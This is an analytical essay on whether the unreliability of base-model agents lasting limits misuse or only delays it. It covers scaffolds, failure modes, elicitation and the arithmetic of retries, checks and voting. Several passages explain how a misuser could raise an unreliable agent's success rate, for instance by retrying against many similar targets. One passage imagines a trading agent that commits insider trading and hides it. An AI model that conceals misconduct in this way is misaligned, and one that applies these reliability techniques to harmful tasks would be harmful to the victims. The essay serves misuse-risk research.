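# Does the unreliability of base-model agents limit their misuse, or only delay it?

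## Base models, agents and what is in dispute

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, not to answer questions, follow instructions or refuse requests. Developers make one as the first stage of building a chatbot or a coding assistant, and some publish it, so anyone with the hardware can download and run it. People have nonetheless used base models as agents by connecting their output to a program that carries out commands on a computer. These agents sometimes work but often fail. Some people think this unreliability makes base models of little use to anyone who wants to do harm, while others think it only delays the harm.

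### How developers make a base model

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a program generates longer text by drawing one token from this distribution, appending it to the run, and repeating the process with the longer run. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce its prediction error. This procedure does not reward the model for completing tasks. A base model given an exam question will produce whatever plausibly follows such a question in a document, which may be an answer or the next four questions.

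Post-training is everything a developer does to the weights after that. It is mainly fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule grades the model's own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It is usually the smaller part of the work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion weights. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about 9, at an estimated total cost of $2.75 million. Someone who downloads a base model therefore gets the more expensive part for free. Most individuals still couldn't afford nine days on such a cluster, and only experiments can show how little post-training would be enough for a given purpose.

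### How a loop turns text into action

In an agent loop, a model writes an action, then a program executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The software that runs the loop is called the scaffold, or harness. It sets the prompt format, supplies tools and memory, and contains the rules for handling errors and stopping.

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a scaffold that lets base models attempt tasks such as fixing a bug from a terminal. They presented the task as the log of a terminal session already under way rather than as a chat. In their sample log, the model writes that it needs to find the relevant file, then writes a command to list every Python file with "models" in its name. The scaffold stops the model, runs the command and pastes in the output, which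 is two file names, one for the code and one for its tests. The model then writes that it should read the failing test and adds a command to print it. The model is only predicting text, and the scaffold runs the commands in that text. In a successful run, the model goes on to edit the code, run the tests and, once they pass, write the marker that submits the work. The scaffold allows thirty steps. The first three steps of each log come from an instruction-trained model's attempt at the same task.

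A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every action and result. A verifier is anything that distinguishes a successful attempt from a failed one, such as a test suite, another model or a person. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that people have checked by hand, uses an automatic verifier. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes how it restores the project to its state before the human fix, applies the agent's change and runs the project's real tests. Tests often exist before an agent starts fixing a bug, but nobody has written them for many other tasks people might want done.

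A score on such a test depends on both the model and the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, reports that the post-trained model Claude Sonnet 4 solves 64.9% of SWE-bench Verified in a minimal scaffold and 72.7% in its vendor's scaffold.

### Simulacra

When a base model continues the log, the usual terms for describing who is fixing the bug come from *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture. In those terms, the model is a simulator, and the programmer at the terminal is a simulacrum, a character or process that the model portrays while continuing a text. Simulacra are short-lived. If the scene in the text changes, something else can replace the programmer, and the network's training gives it no stake in whether the programmer succeeds.

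Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. Unlike a human player, a language model asked to think of an object does not settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a base model writing as a competent programmer has not settled on that character. The log so far may fit an expert, a beginner who is about to give up, and the writer of a tutorial who will stop once the point is made, and each new token narrows the possibilities a little. Presumably a log that already contains a few blunders makes further blunders more likely.

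Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no agency of its own, but that doesn't make its role-play harmless. They add that once role-play can affect the world through tools such as email, the difference between acting and playing a character who acts starts to look moot. For example, a command to delete a file has the same effect regardless of who, if anyone, intended it.

### What "unreliable" covers

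Several different failures go under this word, and they matter separately because different remedies suit them.

The crudest failure is the malformed action, which the scaffold cannot read or run. *Before They Can Solve*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), reports that many base models cannot reliably produce the well-formed tool calls that a task requires. Qin and colleagues found that an early checkpoint of a Tencent model produced valid tool calls about 80% of the time. A bug fix may need twenty tool calls, so at that rate several would probably be invalid.

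The next most visible failure is repetition, where the model keeps issuing the same command and getting the same output. When a run got stuck in a loop, Qin and colleagues gave it one written hint to try something else, then ended the run if the loop came back. In a sample of 300 runs per model, they ended 3% of runs by the base version of Qwen3.5-35B and 8% of those by the base version of MiMo-V2.5 for this reason. Some models also stop early, submitting their work before they have changed any source files.

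Cases where a model loses the goal are harder to count. The MiMo model often kept exploring the project without editing it, and about a third of its runs produced no change. The Qwen model edited more readily but tended to change the wrong layer of the code or far too much of it.

Base-model agents also often fail to recover from mistakes. After a failed test, the Qwen base model went back and made a valid new edit in 32% of cases, compared with 64% for its post-trained version. For MiMo, the figures were 28% and 57%. The post-trained models ran in a different scaffold, so the gap is not a clean measure of what post-training adds. Even the post-trained models failed to recover in more than a third of cases, so the difference in reliability is one of degree.

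A model that fails a task in any of these ways may still succeed on the next attempt, which is why researchers also report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A tester who runs each task only once can easily mistake an unreliable model, such as one that fixes a given bug one time in ten, for a model that lacks the ability to fix it.

### A warning about the word "base"

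Strictly, a base model has not been trained to follow instructions or earn rewards. Many checkpoints released as "base" in 2025 and 2026 fit that description only loosely. *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's announcement of an open model, states that most "base" releases include some instruction data, and the company published a separate early checkpoint, TrueBase, for people who want one without it. Other developers disclose the practice. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare it for post-training. The pretraining mix in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) includes synthetic datasets in the style of fine-tuning examples.

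Developers also train base models on agent trajectories. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) described a growing trend of adding agent data before post-training, and uses "pre-training" for every stage up to that point. Many developers now run a distinct stage in between, called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one such recipe in detail. Agent trajectories make up a tenth of its training text, drawn from a stock of more than a million that contains some 30 million tool calls. Within these trajectories, the model trains only on the agent's own turns, as it would in fine-tuning. The model is still learning to predict text, but training on records of agents at work has a large effect on how it later performs as an agent. Yu and colleagues suspect that such training helped the only one of their six base models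 that solved any task from scratch, and attribute its success more to familiarity with agent formats than to coding skill.

Papers also use "base" more loosely, which causes confusion. They often apply it to the model a reinforcement-learning run starts from, properly called the starting policy, even when that model has already had instruction training. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* includes GPT-5.5, a fully post-trained commercial system, among its "frozen base models", which means only that the experimenters did not change its weights.

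Mixing many agent trajectories into the training data makes a checkpoint the wrong one for studying what plain text prediction yields. It may still be the right one for studying misuse, because it is what people can actually download.

### Misuse hazard

Misuse hazard is the harm a person could do by directing a model to a harmful end, here through actions the model takes in an agent loop. It differs from the danger of a model that pursues its own aims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper treats mistakes as separate from both.

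The risks of misalignment and misuse need not rise and fall together. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, even though misaligned systems would also be dangerous. They discuss future, generally intelligent agents, but the two risks can also diverge in base models. A simulacrum that disappears when the scene changes is unlikely to sustain a long-running plot of its own. This offers little reassurance about misuse, because a person supplies the goal and remembers it when the model loses track of it. They can also restart the run, delete a bad step, type in a correction, or keep the best of ten attempts.

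The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, treats unreliability as a source of harm, listing it under malfunctions, separately from malicious use. In the dispute over base models, unreliability is also seen as a possible protection, because an agent that wipes the wrong folder hinders criminals as well as honest users. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, so a base model may have no refusals to remove. Once its weights are public, nobody can recall them or monitor how people use them. If the model has the skill for a harmful task, its unreliability may be the main obstacle it presents to misuse.

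Developers rely on arguments of this kind. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" case for safety, in which tests show that a system lacks the capability to cause severe harm. They also caution that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. The strength of an inability case therefore depends on the quality of the testers' elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do through prompts, scaffolds, repeated sampling or light training.

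### Three things "limit" could mean

The claim that unreliability limits misuse could mean that a given base model will not complete some harmful tasks, however many attempts, checks and improvements a person adds. Success rates that stay at zero as effort grows would be evidence for this. Stateful tasks are the natural place to look, because the effects of earlier attempts persist and the user can't start afresh.

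Unreliability could limit misuse by making each success more expensive. An agent that succeeds once in fifty attempts costs about fifty times as much per success as one that never fails, not counting the cost of identifying which attempt worked. That additional cost can be most of the total. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the capacity to run tests was scarcer than the capacity to run models. Whether the higher cost protects anyone depends on how large it is and who is paying. A success would cost about $500 at $10 per attempt, which would deter hardly anybody, but about $500,000 at $10,000 per attempt, which would be too expensive for most individuals but few governments.

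They could also mean a delay, in which a base model fails at a task this year, but a later model, or the same one with better software around it, does it properly some months later. The evidence for a delay is the dates on which models failed at a task and later succeeded. A delay is useful only if defenders use the extra time.

The evidence has to be tested against all three, because the same result can support one and count against another. If a single set of weights has a real ceiling but base models as a class have none, the ceiling lasts only until the next release. A cost multiplier that shrinks every few months only delays anyone willing to wait.

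## The arguments for a lasting limit and for a mere delay

Both sides accept roughly the same description of a base model. They disagree about how much a person can add to it. The case for a lasting limit has four premises:

1. A base model has no goal that persists from one context to the next. Any goals belong to the characters it portrays.
2. Those characters drift as the text grows.
3. Training rewards plausible continuations, which include plausible mistakes.
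4. Seriously harmful projects take many steps, all of which have to serve the same end.

If all four hold, a base model in an agent loop will nearly always fail at such a project, and publishing its weights adds little misuse hazard. The case for a mere delay runs differently:

1. A person can supply the goal and the coherence that the model lacks.
2. A misuser can make many attempts and may need only one success.
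3. Somebody will build agents out of any capable predictor, because agents are worth more.
4. When testers fail to bring out agency in a model, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

On this view, unreliability holds a misuser up only until somebody puts in the effort or releases a better model.

The argument for a lasting limit has to assume that nobody can supply the coherence base-model agents lack from outside without too much effort or expense. Its supporters usually leave this assumption out, but most of the dispute depends on whether it is true.

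### Why a predictor might stay unreliable

The first three premises come from Conjecture's essay on simulators, which a researcher known as janus wrote after long use of GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI. The first is based on pretraining, in which the model never generates text that affects what it reads next, so no prediction scores better because of what happens later. janus sees no reason for such a model to form preferences about consequences. The model would portray an agent with the opposite goal just as readily, and it may put obstacles in a character's way because they fit the story. Villains in stories often fail because they are overconfident, and a model that predicts stories well reproduces that pattern.

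The argument for drift is that the prompt specifies the agent, and the prompt changes with every token, so what each version of the agent writes shapes the next. Only the text still in the context window ties later versions to the original purpose, so one misread error message can change what the agent does for the rest of the log.

Much of the training text records people who were hurried, ignorant or wrong, and a model scores better by predicting their errors than by correcting them. Uncertainty makes this worse, because training rewards a model for spreading probability over several options when the text so far leaves the next step open. A planner would instead pick the best option and stay with it.

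Conjecture generalises these points into the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". A better predictor can portray both a better programmer and a more convincing bad one. More pretraining therefore raises the best performance available without necessarily raising the worst. This supports the case for a lasting limit if a misuser has to take whatever the model produces, but much less so if the misuser can run the model repeatedly and keep the best result, because then the upper bound matters more.

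The essay also contains evidence against the drift premise. janus cites a lack of long-horizon coherence as a reason people don't usually let these models run unattended, but also reports using GPT-3 to simulate processes that stayed continuous for up to hundreds of pages. A person was at the keyboard, presumably steering a good deal, so this doesn't show that GPT-3 could have managed alone. But it suggests that a person could get far more coherence from a weak base model than its unattended runs would indicate.

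Some writers have used the simulator picture to argue for safety. The forum writer porby, in *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism*, calls a system goal-agnostic if nobody could describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and thinks some predictors qualify. Such a system is attractive because people could use it, even if it were very capable, without it acting against them by default. porby does not offer the same reassurance about misuse. Asked about bad actors, porby put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse. porby also expects any character people build on a goal-agnostic model to almost certainly have goals of its own.

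One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, said base models help with safety for one of two reasons. Either agent scaffolds don't work very efficiently, which the commenter thought likely, or researchers can use the models in safety work, for instance to demonstrate what a model could do in the wrong hands. Only the first reason would hold back someone trying to misuse a model, and it depends on the current state of software, which people keep improving.

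### How a predictor becomes an agent

The argument that somebody will build the agent anyway is older than modern language models. It began as a reply to proposals for "tool AI", a system that works out answers and leaves people to act on them, as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Kaj Sotala, who has written widely on AI risk, replied that even if someone built a safe tool, somebody else would soon build an agent, because turning a tool into an agent would be fairly easy and many people would have a reason to do it.

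The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the economic version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that people want money rather than excellent advice about which stock to buy, and that keeping a person in the loop slows a system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the rest can at most double its speed. Branwen expects users to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Base-model agents may well be considerably worse, so his argument implies steady pressure to improve them, not that people will adopt them as they are.

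A common argument for a lasting limit is that people don't want power at the expense of control, just as no army wants a weapon that kills its own soldiers. The argument is sound, and it explains why few people would trust an erratic agent with important work. But the demand for control also gives developers a commercial reason to make agents dependable, and criminals can use dependable agents too.

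*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* replies differently, arguing that the pull towards something more powerful and less safe affects every safe design, so it is not an objection to tools in particular. People will have to solve that coordination problem at some point, and could do so at the tool stage. This is a good reason to keep researching tools, but it gives little reassurance about weights that are already public.

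The tool argument also shows less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It gives reason to expect that somebody will build agents, but not that anyone will make a good one out of a particular base model. A misuser might not use a base model at all. The argument therefore suggests that unreliability only delays the misuse of predictors as a class, but leaves open whether there is a lasting limit on how good an agent built from a given set of weights can be.

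The technical step from predicting to acting is short. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examine how people could safely use a very strong predictor. They assume that it is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier. Users control it by conditioning, which means giving it some observations and sampling what would follow. Prompting is the simplest case. To turn such a model into a planner, a user lists possible actions, asks the model what would follow each one, and picks the action with the best forecast. In symbols, the user chooses the action *a* that maximises

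Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o),

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P is the model's forecast and U is the score the user gives each outcome. The model supplies P and the user supplies U, so the combination pursues a goal even though the model has none.

Hubinger and colleagues regard this direct planning as unsafe. In their example, a planner always takes the action predicted to produce the most happy people, and ends up with a world where people only look happy on camera. Most of the paper covers more careful uses, but they doubt that everyone will be careful, because trying a new condition takes far fewer resources than training a model. They also list misuse as a separate danger, and note that states and terrorist groups would have reason to want access to a strong predictor.

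All this assumes forecasts much better than those of the base models people have tried as agents. With a poor forecaster, the same formula picks actions based on bad forecasts. The paper supports the claim that making an agent out of a predictor is easy, but it doesn't show that the agent would perform well. The usual agent loop is even cruder, because it samples the next action from the text so far without comparing alternatives.

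### What a failure to find agency shows

If testers can't get a base model to act as a competent agent, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. Conjecture leans towards the second explanation. Testers can try only one prompt at a time, and a vast number of prompts would lead a model to attempt any given task, so they are unlikely to have found the best one. Conjecture's essay uses the blogger nostalgebraist's comparison to researchers who meet a superintelligent alien and report only its score on an IQ test it took while blackout drunk and playing eight games of chess. Two years after GPT-3's release, people were still discovering that it could do more than earlier tests had indicated.

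A related claim is that models gain most of their abilities in pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues offer as a guess that fine-tuning mainly targets abilities a model already has, partly because developers spent the vast majority of their computing on pretraining. Pretraining's share has since fallen for some models, including Olmo 3. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay *the void* makes a stronger claim about a model that learned through reinforcement learning to steer stories towards wedding parties. The commenter argues that pretraining built "99%" of the machinery for steering, and that reinforcement learning only made the model more confident about where the story was heading. The figure is rhetorical and isn't based on any measurement. If the idea is right, though, a small amount of training should be enough to turn a base model into a more reliable agent.

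A participant in another LessWrong exchange made a serious argument for the opposite view. Asking a model to think step by step improved its problem-solving almost as soon as people tried it, but nobody had found a comparable prompt for pursuing a goal persistently. The participant argued that if pretraining taught that skill, some prompt should have revealed it by then, and was about 80% confident that pretraining doesn't teach it. The reply was that prompting had never brought out the very long reasoning of later models either. Reinforcement learning did that first, and fine-tuning on about a thousand worked examples was then enough. A tester who had only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the earlier models couldn't be made to reason that way.

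I̶t seems fair to conclude that failed prompts count for little, and that a failure after light training would count for much more.

Base models can be hard to prompt into making a real effort. Hubinger and colleagues include a report that the base version of GPT-3 was harder to get to make a serious attempt at a difficult research problem than its instruction-trained versions were. But if supporters of the delay view blame every failure on poor elicitation, no result could count against their view. They have to say how much effort at elicitation they think is enough for a failure to count.

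### Where the arguments fail when the subject is misuse

Cohen and Hutter offer a much fuller safety argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. An imitation learner learns to do what people would do in the same situation, and a base model is one kind because it imitates people's writing. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A learner that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, whereas an advanced learner imitates humans well. The rest of the paper rebuts six counterarguments, most of which involve some goal-seeking part of the learner taking over its behaviour.

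Their argument covers extinction that the learner itself causes, but not misuse, such as a person directing a learner towards fraud or a break-in. The same reasoning implies that a learner could cause those harms, because many humans have committed fraud and a good imitation of a fraudster commits fraud.

They come closest to the subject when they briefly mention ChaosGPT as an example of someone deliberately casting a model as a dangerous superintelligence. They argue that a human author writing such a story wouldn't know how to take over the world, so the character wouldn't either. That limits the character's competence to roughly the human level, which is more than enough for most crimes. This limit may not be strict. Conjecture cites the Decision Transformer, which learned from random trajectories and still matched the best results of its time in one branch of reinforcement learning.

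Cohen and Hutter also argue that a plan inside a learner has no effect unless something carries it out. Part of a learner might work out how to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account, but no computers appear unless something actually sends the emails. This is a fair answer to the fear that a hidden planner will take over by itself. A misuser, however, can supply the missing step by running the model in an agent loop, where the scaffold sends the emails as soon as the model writes the plan's steps into its output. Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can safely treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning agents. Applying that advice to the release of base-model weights would require a separate argument about misuse.

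The agent's lack of a goal is no more reassuring, because a misuser supplies one. Keeping the agent to that goal takes the misuser's attention, and Branwen's point about overseers gives a rough way to estimate how much this limits them. If a person's own work takes up a share *s* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*s* times as fast. Someone who spends half the time correcting the agent can at best double their output, and someone who spends a tenth of it can at best do ten times as much. An agent that needs correcting every few steps is therefore poorly suited to running a thousand frauds at once.

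Correcting an agent's mistakes also takes skill. The people who would gain most from an agent, because they couldn't do the work themselves, are the least able to notice a plausible mistake. An automatic verifier can make up for this, but where none exists, the case for a lasting limit is stronger than its premise about goals alone would make it.

The claim that one success is enough also depends on three conditions: attempts have to take little money or effort, failures have to leave things as they were, and the misuser has to recognise a success. Someone testing an agent against a copy of a program on their own computer can meet all three. Someone breaking into a live network often can't, because a clumsy first attempt may set off an alarm and alert the defenders to watch for a second. Some failures are also irreversible, as when an agent deletes the files it was supposed to steal. The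 cost of retries can be calculated when they are possible, but they can't make up for an agent's unreliability when the misuser gets only one try.

A discussion under *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism* shows how failures affect honest users and criminals differently. A commenter imagines a firm whose trading agent turns to insider trading. If the agent hides this well, other people bear the losses, and if the firm overestimates its control, it may make a mistake it can't undo. porby replies that many early failures will be visible enough that liability and the wish for a working product should push firms to take some care, though this is no guarantee. Criminals don't expect to compensate bystanders, so they can tolerate damage that would ruin a firm, but they have more to fear from being noticed.

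### What each side predicts

The two cases lead to different expectations about results that researchers can measure, as long as they report how much effort they put in.

| Evidence | If the limit lasts | If it is only a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts at tasks with a verifier | Pass@k levels off well below the post-trained model's pass@1. | Pass@k keeps rising with k and reaches or passes the post-trained model's pass@1. |
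| Better scaffolds and light fine-tuning | Malformed actions become rarer, but the agent still loses the goal and fails to recover from mistakes. | A small fraction of the developer's post-training budget closes most of the gap. |
| Longer tasks | Success falls to about zero beyond some length, and extra effort barely moves that length. | Extra effort keeps extending the length of task that the agent can finish. |
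| Stateful tasks | Success stays near zero even after people practise on copies. | Practice on copies carries over to the real task. |
| Successive releases | New base models fail in the same ways and about as often. | Each generation fails less often, and the gap shrinks within months or a few years. |
| Real misuse | People still carry out most of the steps, and agents' errors regularly stop them. | Agents carry out a growing share of the steps, and their errors cost offenders little. |

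The results may differ from row to row. Retries might close the gap on tasks with a test suite but not help at all on stateful ones, in which case unreliability would limit some kinds of misuse and only delay others.

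## What retries and checks can recover, in numbers

Suppose an agent has to move a small program from an old version of a programming language to a new one. The job takes 100 edits, each edit builds on the ones before it, and the program runs only if all of them are right. If the agent gets each edit right with probability *p*, however the others went, it gets *n* edits right in a row with probability

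P = pⁿ.

If an agent gets each edit right with probability p = 0.95, its chance P of completing a job of n = 100 edits without a mistake is 0.59%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the same reasoning, applied to the tokens of a text, to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues. It notes that people have used this reasoning to predict a hard limit on what language models can do. The multiplication is correct, but it leaves out anything a person does after a mistake.

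### Rerunning the whole job

The simplest remedy is to start again. If the user can restore the old program before each run and can tell reliably whether a run worked, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ.

A 99% chance of at least one success requires k = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − P) runs, where P is the chance that a single run succeeds. In the example, this comes to 776 runs, which cost about $78 at ten cents each. The first success takes 169 runs on average.

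Testers don't know P and have to estimate it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that later papers use. The tester makes *m* attempts at a problem, counts the *c* successes, and computes

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *m* are all failures. The tester then averages over problems. With ten attempts, one success and k = 5, the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed 10% straight into the simpler formula gives 41%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, the estimator is valid only if the attempts are independent draws from the model on the same problem.

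### Going back one step

If the user has a perfect check after every edit and can undo a bad one, each edit takes 1/p attempts on average, so the whole job takes n/p, or about 105 attempts. A budget of 111 attempts gives a 99% chance of finishing, compared with 77,600 edits for the 776 full reruns.

| Edits in the job | Chance that one run succeeds | Full runs for a 99% chance of one success | Average edits with a check and undo at each step |
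|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 11 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 58 | 53 |
| 100 | 0.59% | 776 | 105 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | about 131,000 | 211 |

The number of full reruns needed grows exponentially with the number of edits, because every edit has to succeed in the same run. Each extra edit multiplies the number of runs by about 1/p, so 13 or 14 extra edits double it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reruns waste work when a task has two subproblems. One run may solve the first and another the second, yet neither run solves the task. If the agent can undo a mistake, it loses one edit and keeps the earlier work, so the attempts needed for each step add up instead of multiplying.

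The check alone doesn't achieve this. If it stops a run at the first mistake but the user has to start again from the first edit, the job takes about 3,360 edits on average. That is a fifth of what blind reruns take, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the job.

Checks don't have to come after every step, though. If the user can check and restore only every *m* edits, the average is n/pᵐ. Checking every ten edits takes 167 edits for the job, and checking every fifty takes 1,300. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, derive a similar relation for a system that has no verifier and votes instead. It asks a model for the same step several times and accepts an answer once it leads every rival by *v* votes. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote is right with probability

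1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ).

In the example, a lead of four votes at each edit would finish the job correctly 99.9% of the time, for about 444 edits.

Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs and more than a million moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small post-trained model, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The system made no errors. The puzzle suited the method unusually well, because the prompt contained the winning strategy, each call received the complete position of the discs, and a program could instantly check whether two answers matched. Voting also needs the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. If a model usually makes the same mistake, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win.

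### When the check is wrong

With full reruns, about 59 of 10,000 runs succeed and 9,941 fail. If the final check passes every success but also wrongly passes 1% of the failures, it accepts about 99 failed runs. Only 59 of the 158 accepted runs, or 37%, are then real successes.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If the check accepts a share τ of good runs and a share *f* of bad ones, and the user picks at random among the accepted runs, the chance of ending up with a good one approaches

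τP / (τP + f(1 − P))

as the number of runs grows, and never exceeds it. Further runs can't raise this ceiling, because they bring in false successes at the same rate as true ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this their main objection to the hope that weak models can match strong ones by trying often enough. Wrong rejections are a smaller problem. If the check never accepts a failure but throws out half the good runs, the user needs about twice as many runs and loses nothing else.

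The share of accepted runs that are real successes depends on how *f* compares with P. For that share to reach 99% in the example, the check could pass only about one in 16,600 failed runs. If the job took 200 edits and the check kept its original 1% error, only about one in every 290 accepted runs would be a real success.

A second, independent check with the same error rate would raise the 37% to 98%. But independent checks are hard to find. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight language-model judges, so a second model often misses the same mistake as the first.

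Moving the imperfect check from the end of the run to after every edit helps more than repeating it. With the same 1% error rate, about 95% of finished jobs are then correct. Each edit produces 19 good candidates for every bad one, so the check has few chances to accept a bad one, whereas full runs produce 168 bad results for every good one. Liu and colleagues calculate that to finish N steps with an overall failure rate below δ, the share of errors among accepted steps must stay below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), which is roughly δ/N. For 99% reliability over 100 steps, that is about one accepted error in 10,000. Extra retries don't lower this share; they only make the agent less likely to get stuck.

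Some harmful tasks have a good built-in check. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker can usually tell whether an intrusion worked, because success yields access or a hidden piece of information. They treat the verifiers in this field as perfect. That seems right for the final result, but much less so for the intermediate steps, where there may be no sign that the agent has made a mistake.

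### When there is no second try

All this assumes that the user can restore the earlier state after a mistake, which isn't possible in a stateful task, such as logging in to an account that locks after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues set k = 1 for such tasks, which leaves the example agent with a success rate of 0.59%. It would need p = 0.9999, or one mistake in 10,000 steps, to reach 99% in a single run of 100 steps.

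Few tasks, however, consist entirely of irreversible steps. Reading a file changes nothing, and an agent can often redraft a message many times before sending it. If a perfect check and retries cover 90 of the 100 steps and the other ten are irreversible, the job has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of success. With only one irreversible step, the chance is 95%. The number of irreversible steps therefore matters more than the length of the job.

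The limit of one try (k = 1) also applies to each target separately, so an attacker who would accept any of a thousand similar targets gets a thousand tries, as long as a failure at one doesn't alert the others. This is probably the weakest point in the case for a lasting limit on stateful tasks. It applies much more to crimes of opportunity than to attacks on a chosen victim, and it depends on how quickly defenders share warnings.

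### Why average scores overstate what retries add

The pass@k formula applies to one task with one value of P. Putting a model's average score into it treats every task as equally hard. In an example from Iyengar, a small open model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been that hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them. Using each problem's own success rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

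Chen and colleagues' results show the same gap at a larger number of tries. Codex, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on code, solved 28.8% of their problems in one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard, with a 28.8% chance of success per attempt, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. Their sample problems include one that Codex got right 90% of the time and one that it got right 0.5% of the time. Reaching a 99% chance of success takes two attempts on the first and 919 on the second.

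A model with a higher average success rate on a single attempt can fall behind when retries are allowed. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a toy example with three tasks. One model's success rates on them are 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other's are 5%, 10% and 25%. The first model averages 53% on a single attempt and the second 13%, but the average chance of solving a task within twenty attempts is 67% for the first and 84% for the second.

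If P is zero, no number of retries helps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, illustrate this with a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director before it can look up the nationality, so an attempt limited to one search can't find the answer by searching.

### Errors that spread and errors that get repaired

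Mistakes within a run aren't independent either. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks falls faster than pⁿ beyond a length somewhere between ten and a few hundred items. It explains this with a model in which errors at different positions influence one another.

Longer jobs can also make the same steps harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a reasoning model 24-step chains of simple arithmetic and 48-step chains that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao set the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell to that of a short task. Splitting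 up a job can therefore raise p as well as reduce the work repeated in each retry, although someone has to verify the intermediate value.

Other features of real runs make the simple formula too pessimistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors cluster in a small number of key tokens, so the length that matters may be much shorter than *n*, and that models routinely correct their own errors later. Suppose the agent in the example fixed its mistakes at the recovery rates Qin and colleagues measured for the Qwen model (32% before post-training and 64% after), which is a generous assumption. At the base model's rate, its effective error rate would fall from 5% to 3.4%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 0.59% to about 3%. At the post-trained model's rate, the error rate would fall to 1.8% and the chance of finishing would rise to about 16%.

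### The half-life model

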